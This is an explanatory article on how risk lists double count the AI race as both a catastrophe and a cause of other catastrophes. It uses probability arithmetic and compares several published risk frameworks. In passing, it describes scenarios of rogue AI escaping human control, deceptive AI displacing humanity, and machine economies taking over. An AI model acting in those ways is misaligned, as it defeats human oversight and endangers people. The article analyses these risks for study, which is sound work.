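# Double counting the AI race as both a risk and a cause of other risks

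## Why probabilities of risks and of their causes do not add

Double counting in risk assessment is the error of adding figures that cover some of the same events, so that those events enter the total twice. It can happen with the artificial intelligence (AI) race, the pressure on companies and states to develop and deploy AI faster than their rivals, at the expense of caution. Researchers who list catastrophic AI risks sometimes give the race its own entry, beside entries such as terrorists building a weapon with AI or an AI system escaping human control. They may also hold that the race makes those other catastrophes more likely. A reader who adds up the probabilities on such a list can count the same catastrophe twice, under both the race and the entry that describes what happened.

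In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) call harm "catastrophic" if it reaches about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, and "existential" if humanity could never fully recover from it. The arithmetic for combining probabilities is the same for both kinds of harm.

### Pathways, risk factors and multipliers

A pathway is the way a catastrophe directly comes about. Common examples are misuse (someone sets out to do harm with AI), accident (an organisation does great harm with AI through error or carelessness) and rogue AI (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people fail to stop it).

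A risk factor, or amplifier, is a condition that makes catastrophes on one or more pathways more likely. Ice on a road plays this role for crashes, because it makes cars more likely to collide head-on and more likely to leave the road. A police force that recorded crashes under "collision", "left the road" and "ice" would count many of them twice.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explicitly separate risks from the factors that worsen them. Their "core risks" are loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful regime or set of values. They list racing as a worsening factor, along with the spread of powerful AI to many actors and the arrival of dangerous new technologies. They write that racing leaves developers less able to be cautious, to notice signs of danger, or to do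 the research that would make AI systems pursue the intended goals.

Racing raises different risks in different ways. Grey and Segerie argue that it raises the risk of misuse because powerful systems reach malicious people before developers have put security measures in place, and the risk of rogue AI because it leaves less time for research and testing. They attribute both effects to the same sequence. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens its competitors'. The competitors then cut their testing too. All of them end up with less safety than they would have liked, and in roughly the same relative positions as before.

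The multiplier measures the strength of such an effect. It is the probability of a catastrophe on a pathway with racing, divided by its probability without racing. A multiplier of 2 means that racing doubles the risk, 1 means that it makes no difference, and anything below 1 means that it makes the pathway safer. Each pathway has its own multiplier, and its size depends on more than the presence of competition. Drug makers also compete to be first to market, but Grey and Segerie note that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive testing before approval and unsafe drugs expose a company to lawsuits and loss of reputation. Any figure for the AI multiplier is a judgment, because nobody can observe a world without the race to compare with the actual one.

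Whether something counts as a pathway or a risk factor depends partly on who is classifying it. Grey and Segerie, for instance, put accidents among the amplifiers, next to race dynamics. The classification of war also varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a scenario in which the race to develop AI raises tension between countries until a war breaks out. The harm comes from the rivalry, not from anything an AI system does. If the list of pathways contains only misuse, accident and rogue AI, this war is a race-only catastrophe, meaning that competition causes it and it falls under no other pathway on the list. Barnett and Scher's list includes "war", so the same war is not race-only there. Whether any race-only catastrophes exist is disputed, and part of the dispute is about how many pathways to list.

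### When probabilities add

The probability that at least one of several events happens equals the sum of their probabilities only if no two of them can happen together. Sheffield's MIT lecture slides, *Axioms of probability and inclusion-exclusion*, include this condition in one of the axioms: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B have no outcome in common.

A die shows what happens without the condition. The chance of an even number is one half, and so is the chance of a number above three. The sum is 1, which would make it certain that one or the other comes up. But a roll of one or three is neither even nor above three. The sum is too high because four and six belong to both groups and have entered it twice. The general rule, which mathematicians call inclusion-exclusion, subtracts the overlap:

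P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For the die, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, which is correct. The course text *Probability* presents simple addition as a special case of this rule and warns students not to use it unless the events are mutually exclusive.

Often the size of the overlap is unknown. Two bounds still hold, for any number of events:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities, and never more than 100%

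The lower bound holds because at least one of the events happens whenever the most likely one does. The upper bound holds because the sum counts, at least once, every outcome in which any of the events happens. The true value equals the lower bound when the other events happen only if the most likely one does, and it equals the sum when no two of the events can happen together.

Suppose that misuse has a probability of 4% and rogue AI a probability of 6%. If the two cannot both happen, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of the other, both happen with a probability of 0.24% and the chance of at least one is 9.76%. If a misuse catastrophe never occurs without a rogue-AI catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 6%. The first two figures are close, so adding small probabilities of unrelated events usually gives about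 the right total. A cause and its effects are related, so their overlap can be large.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the premise that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks, and argues that racing increases them because racers put risk reduction second to arriving first. The risks are independent in the sense that fixing one would not fix the others. For example, AI systems that reliably did what their makers intended would remove one risk, but people could still misuse them. Statistical independence is a stronger condition, and risks that share a cause tend not to meet it. As long as nobody knows how intense the race will be, learning of one catastrophe is some evidence that the race is intense, and therefore that the others are more likely.

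Replacing probabilities with expected losses, such as the expected number of deaths, does not help either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the expected total loss equals the sum of the expected losses in each domain, however the domains depend on each other, provided no loss is counted twice. If misuse and a rogue system each kill people in the same year, the expected deaths can be added without correction as long as each death is counted under only one domain. But if a rogue system kills people because a company rushed it out, and an analyst counts those deaths under both "rogue AI" and "race", the sum is wrong.

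### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an analyst estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe over a fixed period. Without racing, the probability is 2% for misuse, 1% for accident and 3% for rogue AI, for a total of 6%. Racing doubles these probabilities to 4%, 2% and 6%, and adds a 1% chance of a race-only catastrophe, such as a war over who will lead in AI. The analyst assigns each catastrophe to exactly one of these four categories, so they are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added. For now, the analyst treats the race as certain.

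Counting by pathway means assigning each catastrophe to the one pathway through which it happened:

| Counting by pathway | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misuse | 4% |
| Accident | 2% |
| Rogue AI | 6% |
| Race-only | 1% |
| **Total** | **13%** |

Counting by cause means crediting a risk factor with every catastrophe that would not have happened without it. The other rows then keep only the catastrophes that would have happened anyway:

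| Counting by cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misuse, without racing | 2% |
| Accident, without racing | 1% |
| Rogue AI, without racing | 3% |
| Racing | 7% |
| **Total** | **13%** |

The 7% consists of the two points that racing adds to misuse, the one it adds to accident, the three it adds to rogue AI, and the race-only point. It is also the attributable risk of racing, meaning the fall in total probability if the race disappeared and all else stayed the same: 13% would drop to 6%. (The two descriptions agree only if racing never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. If it prevented some, the fall would be smaller than the number of catastrophes it causes.)

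Both tables are correct, and they have the same total. The race row is 1% if it measures the probability of a catastrophe that comes from competition and belongs to no other pathway, and 7% if it measures how much of the risk would disappear without competition.

The error comes from taking the first three rows of one table and the last row of the other:

| Mixed table | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misuse | 4% |
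| Accident | 2% |
| Rogue AI | 6% |
| Racing | 7% |
| **Total** | **19%** |

This total double-counts the catastrophes from misuse, accident or rogue AI that would not have happened without the race. Their 6% is included in both the first three rows and the fourth. Inclusion-exclusion corrects the sum by subtracting this overlap once. The three pathways together have a probability of 12%, racing accounts for 7%, and 6% belongs to both, so the chance of a catastrophe is 12 + 7 − 6 = 13%.

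The faulty 19% is still a valid upper bound, since a sum of correct entries can never fall below the true probability of at least one, but it is a poor estimate. Including racing as a cause raises the total by six points. The assumption that the pathways exclude each other matters much less. If the analyst had treated the four rows of the first table as independent events, the chance of at least one would have been about 12.4%, roughly half a point below the sum of those rows.

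The mixed table can easily mislead readers because each of its rows is correct when read alone. If rogue AI became impossible and all else stayed the same, the total would fall by six points, from 13% to 7%. If racing stopped, it would fall by seven. Doing both would lower it by ten points rather than thirteen, leaving misuse at 2% and accident at 1%, because three of the seven points removed by ending the race are rogue-AI catastrophes already counted in the six.

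"The probability of an AI race" can also have a third meaning, the chance that a race happens at all. That number is not a probability of catastrophe, so it does not belong in any of the three tables. It is used earlier in the calculation, to weight the probabilities of catastrophe with and without a race. If a race had only a 50% chance of happening, the total probability of catastrophe would be 9.5%, halfway between 6% and 13%, and the attributable risk would be 3.5 points instead of seven. Adding the 50% to the other rows would make no sense, but a reader could make that mistake if the list is headed only "probability".

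### The share of a pathway that racing accounts for

The multiplier determines how much of a pathway belongs to the race. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe on the pathway without racing, and m the multiplier. With racing the probability is mp. Racing has added mp − p, and as a share of the whole this is

(mp − p) / mp = (m − 1) / m

The baseline p cancels out, so the share is the same for a rare catastrophe as for a likely one. With a multiplier of 2, the share is one half, which is why racing accounted for half of each of the three pathways in the example. A multiplier of 1.2 gives one sixth, and a multiplier of 5 gives four fifths. A race-only catastrophe has zero probability without racing, so the multiplier has no finite value and the share is 100%.

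The formula also works in reverse. If racing is responsible for a share s of the rogue-AI risk, it multiplies that risk by 1/(1 − s). Blaming the race for 90% of the risk is therefore equivalent to claiming that racing makes it ten times as likely, though the second claim sounds much bolder. If a catastrophe needs both a race and weak regulation, an analyst may credit it in full to each, so the shares of different causes can sum to more than 100%.

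The size of the double-counting error depends on how much racing multiplies the other risks. With the same invented baseline of 6% and the same one percentage point of race-only risk, a multiplier of 1.2 gives a correct total of 8.2% and a mixed total of 9.4%. With a multiplier of 5, the correct total is 31% and the mixed total is 55%. One race row, counted by cause, can at most double the correct total, because racing cannot be responsible for more catastrophes than there are. Each further risk factor that an analyst enters in the same way can add as much as the correct total again.

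A list of risks can contain overlapping entries without error, but it is a mistake to add the entries, or to rank by them without checking what each figure measures. A funder choosing between interventions may do either. In the example, racing comes last when the analyst counts by pathway and first when the analyst counts by cause. Sienicki and Sienicki score competition separately from misuse, autonomous misalignment (their term for what makes an AI system go rogue) and organisational failure, but they also write that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms and is then not a separate starting point for a catastrophe. They acknowledge that their pathways are not mutually exclusive and that combining the scores would require an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence, which they do not attempt. They count nothing twice, because they put no numbers on the scores and do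 not add them.

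## The 2023 overview that lists the AI race beside three other risks

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also give competition a separate entry. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and wrote the overview for a wide audience. They name four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause harm on a large scale, for example by designing a pathogen or entrenching a dictatorship.
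- AI race: competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe AI systems or to hand control over to them.
- Organisational risks: accidents happen because AI systems and the organisations that develop them are complex.
- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves.

### Four kinds of cause

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks by type of cause. They call malicious use an intentional cause, the race an environmental or structural one, organisational risk an accidental one, and rogue AI an internal one, because the danger comes from the technology itself. Causes of different types can work together. For example, a forest fire started by an arsonist during a drought has both an intentional and an environmental cause.

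"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes all four risks as "proximate causes" in its conclusion. A proximate cause is usually the one closest to the harm. The label suits a terrorist better than it suits competition, which mostly acts by changing what companies and governments decide about testing, security and deployment.

Other categories overlap too. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues include people who deliberately release AI agents that nobody controls. They cite ChaosGPT, which an open-source project built using GPT-4 a month after the model's release and instructed to "destroy humanity". It got no further than compiling research on nuclear weapons and sending tweets, but a more capable successor could count as both malicious use and a rogue AI.

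### One leak, three categories

Near the end of the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how the four sources interact. One of their examples has four steps:

1. A race between companies pushes them to develop AI quickly.
2. One company cuts its spending on information security.
3. One of its AI systems leaks.
4. Someone with malicious intent obtains the system and uses it to do harm.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that the race can increase organisational risks, which in turn can make malicious use more likely. It does not assign the resulting catastrophe to a category, and the text offers support for three.

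It could count as malicious use, because the last step is deliberate. The chapter on malicious use includes a fictional story with a similar ending. A biotechnology startup shares an AI model with approved researchers, the full model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions of people.

It could also be an organisational risk. Hendrycks and colleagues include accidental leaks of AI systems, and theft of them by malicious people, in their summary of that category. In the chapter's invented story, executives at an AI company overrule their chief risk officer and release a model with weak safeguards. Terrorists then use the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments. The direct harm is again deliberate, but this time the story illustrates a poor safety culture.

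The catastrophe could instead be counted under the AI race, because without a race the company would have kept its security budget. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the 1984 Bhopal disaster this way. Toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people, after the company had cut back on maintenance and staff training as profits fell. Observers often attribute the cuts to competitive pressure, so the disaster appears in the race chapter. The organisational chapter covers the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Poor maintenance contributed to both leaks, but the Soviet facility faced little competition.

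The overview divides the other historical accidents in the same way. The race chapter includes the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people. The organisational chapter includes the Challenger, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island accidents as evidence that disasters happen even when competition is weak.

Sorting future AI accidents this way would mean counting them by cause, so organisational risks would include only the accidents that would have happened without a race. But when Hendrycks and colleagues write that a race increases organisational risks, they must be including accidents that the race brings about, which is counting by pathway. Both usages are reasonable in a discussion of causes, but anyone who assigns probabilities to the categories has to choose one.

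Suppose a reader gives the leak catastrophe a probability of 2% and enters it under all three headings. The entries add up to 6%. Inclusion-exclusion for three events subtracts the overlap of each pair and then adds back the overlap of all three:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Here all three headings refer to the same event, so every term is 2% and the result is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2%. The last term is needed because the three subtractions remove the event entirely.

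Hendrycks and colleagues give two further examples of connected risks, and both make the risks harder to count separately. In one, a race and weak organisational safety lead researchers to mistake general improvements in AI for progress on safety. Development speeds up, which intensifies the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, until a company releases one that people cannot control. Because each problem worsens the other, ending the race would prevent some organisational failures, and better organisations would weaken the race. An analyst could therefore credit either remedy with preventing the same catastrophe.

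In the other example, military competition produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, which make a loss of control deadlier. The race then makes such an event more severe as well as more likely. Because the multiplier compares probabilities, it captures the extra deaths only if they turn a lesser disaster into a catastrophe, and not if the event would have been a catastrophe anyway.

### Which harms belong only to the race

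Most of the harms in the race chapter could also go under one of the other three headings:

| Harm in the race chapter | Other category |
|---|---|
| A company neglects safety to be first and releases a dangerous system | Organisational risks or rogue AIs |
| Terrorists use cheap autonomous weapons | Malicious use |
| A military laboratory automates bioweapons research and leaks a pathogen | Organisational risks |
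| A military gives its weapons more autonomy and loses control of them | Rogue AIs |
| AI systems take over AI research, and progress outruns people's ability to manage it | Rogue AIs |
| Competition favours AI systems with selfish traits, such as deception, which eventually displace humanity | Rogue AIs |

A few are candidates for race-only catastrophes:

| Harm in the race chapter | Why it may be race-only |
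|---|---|
| Leaders go to war more readily because autonomous weapons spare their own soldiers | The list has no entry for war |
| A state cannot trace a cyberattack and retaliates against the wrong country | The list has no entry for war |
| Automated defence systems respond to a false alarm and escalate before people can intervene | Each side automated because it feared falling behind |
| Companies replace their workers with AI, causing mass unemployment | No one intends harm and no system malfunctions |
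| People hand over so many tasks that they lose their skills and their control over society | The handover is gradual and voluntary |

The second table depends on some debatable choices. The escalating false alarm, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "flash war", starts with a malfunction, so it could count as an accident. They compare it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. But in their fictional scenario, military leaders know that automation could cause accidental escalation. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Classifying the war by the decision to automate, rather than by the malfunction, would put it under the AI race.

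The gradual handover of control also appears in both the rogue-AI chapter and the race chapter. In the rogue-AI chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues describe people ceding power to groups of AI systems that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. A society that becomes helpless while its AI systems keep working as intended would be a case of the race risk alone. If the systems later turn against people, it is also a case of rogue AI. The race chapter's story about an automated economy ends this way.

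Mass unemployment is the weakest candidate for a catastrophe that only the AI race entry covers, because it might not harm a tenth of humanity and so might not count as a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues present it mainly as a source of inequality and of dependence on AI and its owners. A list that includes war, like Barnett and Scher's, would also cover the wars. The strongest remaining candidate is people losing control over society without any AI going rogue, but a longer list could include that as a pathway too.

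### The case for a separate category

Hendrycks and colleagues say the race differs from the other sources because it can produce an outcome that is "in no one's best interest". They call this a collective action problem, in which each party's decision makes sense for that party but the combined result is bad for everyone.

The overview illustrates the race with invented figures. Military leaders might estimate that more autonomous weapons bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If they regard the war as a struggle for survival, they may accept the 10%. If two rivals both reason this way and their risks are independent, neither gains much of an advantage over the other, and the chance that at least one loses control is 19%, even though neither is malicious, careless or mistaken about the danger.

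A remedy aimed at one participant may therefore fail, because a company that slows down for safety can lose ground to one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues point to OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to see commercialisation as necessary. These histories fit the argument, but they cannot show what either company would have done without competitors.

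*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes remedies for the race that mostly apply to all competitors at once. They include safety regulation with a common standard, international agreements that governments can verify and enforce, and possibly public control of general-purpose AI through a joint project similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. For malicious use, the paper recommends restricting access to dangerous systems and improving defences against pandemics. For organisational risks, it recommends audits, better information security and a chief risk officer. For rogue AIs, it puts more weight on technical research.

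The remedies do not divide perfectly along these lines. For rogue AIs, for instance, the paper also proposes an international off-switch, which would need the cooperation of the United States, the United Kingdom and China. But the division still helps someone decide what to do. Regulation could have relieved the pressure on the company in the leak example, an audit could have found its weak security, and early detection of the pathogen could have limited an attack. Putting the example under three headings shows these three places to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce their categories as "risk sources that warrant intervention", and the overlap does no harm for that purpose.

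### The objection

A critic can accept that races need their own remedies and still object to listing them beside misuse and rogue AI. If competition usually does its damage through the other categories, it explains why catastrophes become more likely, while the other entries describe what happens. Sienicki and Sienicki give this view some support, writing that competitive pressure may affect how thoroughly developers evaluate a system, who gets access to it, its safety margins, when it is released, and how willing rivals are to coordinate if something goes wrong. An analyst would need evidence for each effect in the setting under study. They also caution that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can increase it.

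The same objection applies to organisational risks. Poor information security leads to deaths only when someone misuses a leaked system. Removing only the race from the list would therefore leave the overlap between organisational risks and malicious use. A consistent reform would move every condition that does harm through another risk to a second list, much as Barnett and Scher separate core risks from the factors that worsen them. It would also need new pathways for wars and for the gradual loss of control, or those catastrophes would no longer be counted.

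### Probabilities that readers add

Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability for any of their four categories. Apart from the invented 10% and 99%, the probabilities they mention include President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. They also suggest reducing existential risk from AI to a negligible level, such as less than 0.001% per century, but that target is for the total risk and doesn't require dividing it among the categories. They therefore don't double-count any risk, though readers who assign their own probabilities to the categories may do so.

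One sentence in the overview could encourage double counting. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to end AI races through cooperation "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". This most naturally means that more existential catastrophes would involve an unchecked race than any other single cause. It does not imply that race-only catastrophes are more likely than misuse or rogue AI. A reader who gives the race the largest number on the list and leaves the other numbers at their full values reproduces the mixed table from the invented example.

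### A separate score for competition

Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis, make the structure of such a list more explicit. They define a score for each of four pathways, and each score is a function of several factors:

- Misuse depends on the AI's capability, its access to outside systems, the severity of the harmful use and the weakness of safeguards.
- Organisational failure depends on capability, access, the organisation's vulnerability and the weakness of safeguards.
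- Competition depends on capability, access, competitive pressure and the weakness of safeguards.
- Autonomous misalignment depends on capability, access, the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards, and also on the system's autonomy, persistence and strategic competence.

All four functions include weak safeguards, but only one explicitly includes competitive pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki write that competition may weaken safeguards. If it does, and if weaker safeguards raise each score, then more competition raises all four scores, and it raises the competition score both directly and through the safeguards. In the leak example, the race weakens the company's security, which raises the misuse score even though competitive pressure is not one of its factors.

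They then write the overall score as

ρ_cat = Φ(ρ_auto, ρ_misuse, ρ_org, ρ_comp)

where each ρ is a score and Φ is the function that combines them. They leave Φ unspecified and call it a placeholder. The invented figures from the previous section show why the choice matters, if the scores stand for probabilities of 4% for misuse, 2% for accidents and 6% for rogue AI. The race figure is 7% counted by cause and 1% counted by pathway, and the correct total is 13% either way.

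| Rule for combining the figures | Race counted by cause (7%) | Race counted by pathway (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 19% | 13% |
| Treat them as independent | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Take the largest | 7% | 6% |

Adding the risk figures double-counts harms if the figure for the race includes those it causes through the other risks. Treating the figures as independent ignores their shared causes, and taking the largest ignores all the others. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the combining function Φ open, so they don't commit to any of these rules. They also decline to multiply all the factors together, because a single zero would make the score zero. A system with no autonomy, for example, would score zero even though it could still help a terrorist.

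Their framework includes no way to convert scores into probabilities, and they do not present the scores as an established ranking. A funder cannot use the scores to tell whether competition matters more than misuse, or how far the total would fall if competition eased. Calculating that fall would require choosing Φ and estimating how much competition weakens safeguards.

Sienicki and Sienicki do write an exact equation for existential risk, but they divide it by what happens instead of by cause. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe. Let Q be the probability that humanity, after such a catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. Then

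P(existential outcome) = p(1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

If p is 13%, Q is 90% and the last term is 0.5%, the total is 1.3% + 0.5% = 1.8%. (These numbers are invented too.) The last term includes a gradual and permanent handover of control to AI. Competition may contribute to both terms, but they cannot overlap, because a catastrophe of the specified kind either happens or does not. To find how much of the 1.8% depends on racing, an analyst would have to re-estimate p, Q and the last term for a world without a race.

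## Schemes that treat races only as a cause of other risks

Researchers can avoid counting competition twice by listing it only as a cause of catastrophes, not as a catastrophe itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) takes this approach. Written for AI researchers, it examines 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Its risk categories exclude catastrophes that humanity would survive.

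### The two tiers of ARCHES

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people overall. A virus can kill an animal by overwhelming its immune system, and an AI system that copied itself fast enough might overwhelm civilisation in a similar way.

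They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its effects. They think misalignment is likely unless developers work hard to prevent it. People need particular temperatures, air, water and food, and most large changes to the Earth would take away at least one of these.

The first tier consists of the ways in which a misaligned prepotent system comes into use. Critch and Krueger sort them with a series of questions about the developers, and the first "yes" settles the type:

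1. Was no single team mainly responsible for the system? This is uncoordinated development.
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was, or would become, prepotent? This is unrecognised prepotence.
3. Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, misaligned? This is unrecognised misalignment.
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? This is involuntary deployment.
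5. If every answer is "no", the team deployed the system knowingly. This is voluntary deployment.

The order of the questions prevents overlap. A team that overlooks both the power of its system and its misalignment goes under unrecognised prepotence, because that question comes earlier. Each deployment gets exactly one type, so an analyst could add the probabilities of the five types. (If two such systems came into use, the analyst would have to classify only one of them, such as the first.)

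These questions also settle how to classify some versions of the leak that fitted three headings in the 2023 overview. If a company knows that its system is prepotent and misaligned, and someone steals and deploys it, this counts as an involuntary deployment, regardless of the thief's motive or what had weakened the company's security. But if the thief used a weaker system to design a virus, the catastrophe would fall outside both tiers, because Critch and Krueger exclude weapons that people develop with AI's help.

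The second tier lists four social conditions that make first-tier events more likely: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of people by AI, human enfeeblement (people growing weaker in body or mind because they rely on AI), and poor discussion of extinction risk, for instance because the subject has become politicised. Critch and Krueger place the first tier one causal step from extinction and the second tier two steps away, so in their diagram a race can lead to extinction only through one of the five types of deployment. They call the list of deployment types exhaustive but say the list of social conditions is incomplete.

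### How a race raises each type

In an unsafe development race, as Critch and Krueger describe it, two teams compete for the wealth or power that a successful AI system might bring, and each takes risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. Both may understand the danger and still move resources from safety to performance. Critch and Krueger argue that this raises all five types:

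| Type of deployment | How a race can make it more likely |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Each team releases its work without checking how it combines with the work of others |
| Unrecognised prepotence | Teams spend less on finding out how powerful their systems are |
| Unrecognised misalignment | Teams spend less on finding out whether people could survive the effects |
| Involuntary deployment | Protection against theft and accidental release is harder to set up in a hurry |
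| Voluntary deployment | A military or terrorist group deploys its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its rivals |

They describe a separate mechanism only for involuntary and voluntary deployment. For the other three types, they rely on the general point about diverted resources and on earlier work by Nick Bostrom and by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, so the wording of those rows is an interpretation.

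Critch and Krueger illustrate uncoordinated development with an example of two groups. One deploys a powerful system to manage an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks some key ability and is not prepotent. At about the same time, the other group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds and uses it. Some members of both groups may see the danger, but each group has its own reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because it benefits their own economies.

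The multipliers need not be equal. A race between two companies, with no army or terrorist group involved, would not raise voluntary deployment through the mechanism in the table. Suppose that without a race the five types have probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 1%, in the order of the table. A race triples the first, doubles the next three and leaves voluntary deployment unchanged. The probabilities become 3%, 2%, 4%, 2% and 1%, and the total rises from 6% to 12%. The race doubles the risk overall, although it doubles only three of the five types. In general, the overall multiplier is the average of the separate multipliers, weighted by the probabilities without a race:

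M = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₅m₅) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅)

These figures are invented, and Critch and Krueger assign no probabilities to their types. The calculation shows how an analyst can use the tiers together without double counting, by deriving the race's six points from the five rows instead of adding them to the rows.

### Where the tiers leak

The tiers are less separate than they appear in the diagram. Critch and Krueger discuss the desperate military in their section on races, but note that its decision would itself be a voluntary deployment. An analyst who estimated the risk in each section of the report could count this event under both headings.

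Rivalry also appears in the first tier, where one example of voluntary deployment is a military or terrorist organisation that builds a misaligned prepotent system in the "misguided hope of controlling it to threaten particular adversaries". This example may not belong under voluntary deployment, because an organisation that expects to control the system has arguably failed to recognise its misalignment. The analyst would then have classified the case at the third question, before reaching the fifth.

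Economic displacement is a more serious case of overlap between the tiers. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that outcompete every human institution. Some go into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. Once these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, people have nothing to trade and lose their influence over it. The economy as a whole has become prepotent, and its waste or its use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. No one in particular was responsible for deploying it, and Critch and Krueger conclude that such a takeover "constitutes" uncoordinated development. This puts a first-tier event inside a second-tier entry, so a reader who entered it in both tiers would count it twice.

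Separating degrees of displacement could fix the double counting, but it would leave the second-tier entry with little purpose. Widespread unemployment would remain a second-tier condition, and a self-sufficient machine economy would count only as a first-tier event. Critch and Krueger name no other type of deployment that displacement makes more likely.

War can also cross the boundary. In one form of involuntary deployment, people can live with a system until a conflict destroys so many resources, or so much of their ability to cooperate, that they can no longer survive its effects, even though the system has not changed. If competition over AI had started the conflict, the race would have caused the last step before the catastrophe.

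### The structural argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already argued that analysts should look behind misuse and accidents to the conditions that produce them. They wrote that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, so policymakers concentrate on that step, for example by punishing offenders or training engineers. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that changing one person's behaviour would often do little to change the risk. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

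Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash is an accident if risks are classified by pathway, but classifying them by cause would attribute part of it to competition. It is hard to say how much, because the engineers were also worried about their own jobs.

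Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to armies. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could malfunction. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries gained an advantage by using them to operate at machine speed.

In these examples, competition raises the probability of events that already have a category, as it does in ARCHES. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe the opposite effect, in which AI changes the conditions under which states compete. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a state track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI system, and it could start without anyone misusing one. If such a war grew out of an AI race, it would be race-only on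 a list without an entry for war. The structural argument therefore supports treating competition as a cause, but not limiting its effects to misuse and accidents.

It also doesn't follow that "structural" should become a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, could fit both that category and accidents.

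### Amplifiers in a 2025 textbook

Grey and Segerie use a similar division. Their core categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and a separate part of the chapter covers amplifiers: race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Systemic risks, such as concentrated power, mass unemployment and enfeeblement, come from the way AI becomes part of society, without anyone intending the harm. Critch and Krueger had put enfeeblement and economic displacement in their second tier, as conditions, whereas Grey and Segerie count enfeeblement and the similar problem of mass unemployment among the core risks.

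Grey and Segerie argue that racing raises systemic risks because organisations build AI into critical infrastructure before society can adapt. Their example is algorithmic trading, which contributed to flash crashes because financial firms adopted it for its speed before markets had adequate circuit breakers.

An appendix to *The AI Risk Spectrum* retells a story called the Production Web, adapted from work by Critch and others. Companies automate one department at a time. An automated steelmaker stops buying from human suppliers because they take hours to answer, while automated suppliers take seconds. A chief executive who insists on approving major decisions loses business to faster rivals. Governments that require human oversight lose companies to countries that do not. In the end, people depend on an economy they cannot shut down without immediate collapse.

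This story is almost entirely about competition, which may cause the whole catastrophe. It still fits among the systemic risks, so it is not a race-only catastrophe on this list. Grey and Segerie can treat racing as an amplifier and leave out less than ARCHES does, because their core categories include harms that nobody intends and that no single system causes.

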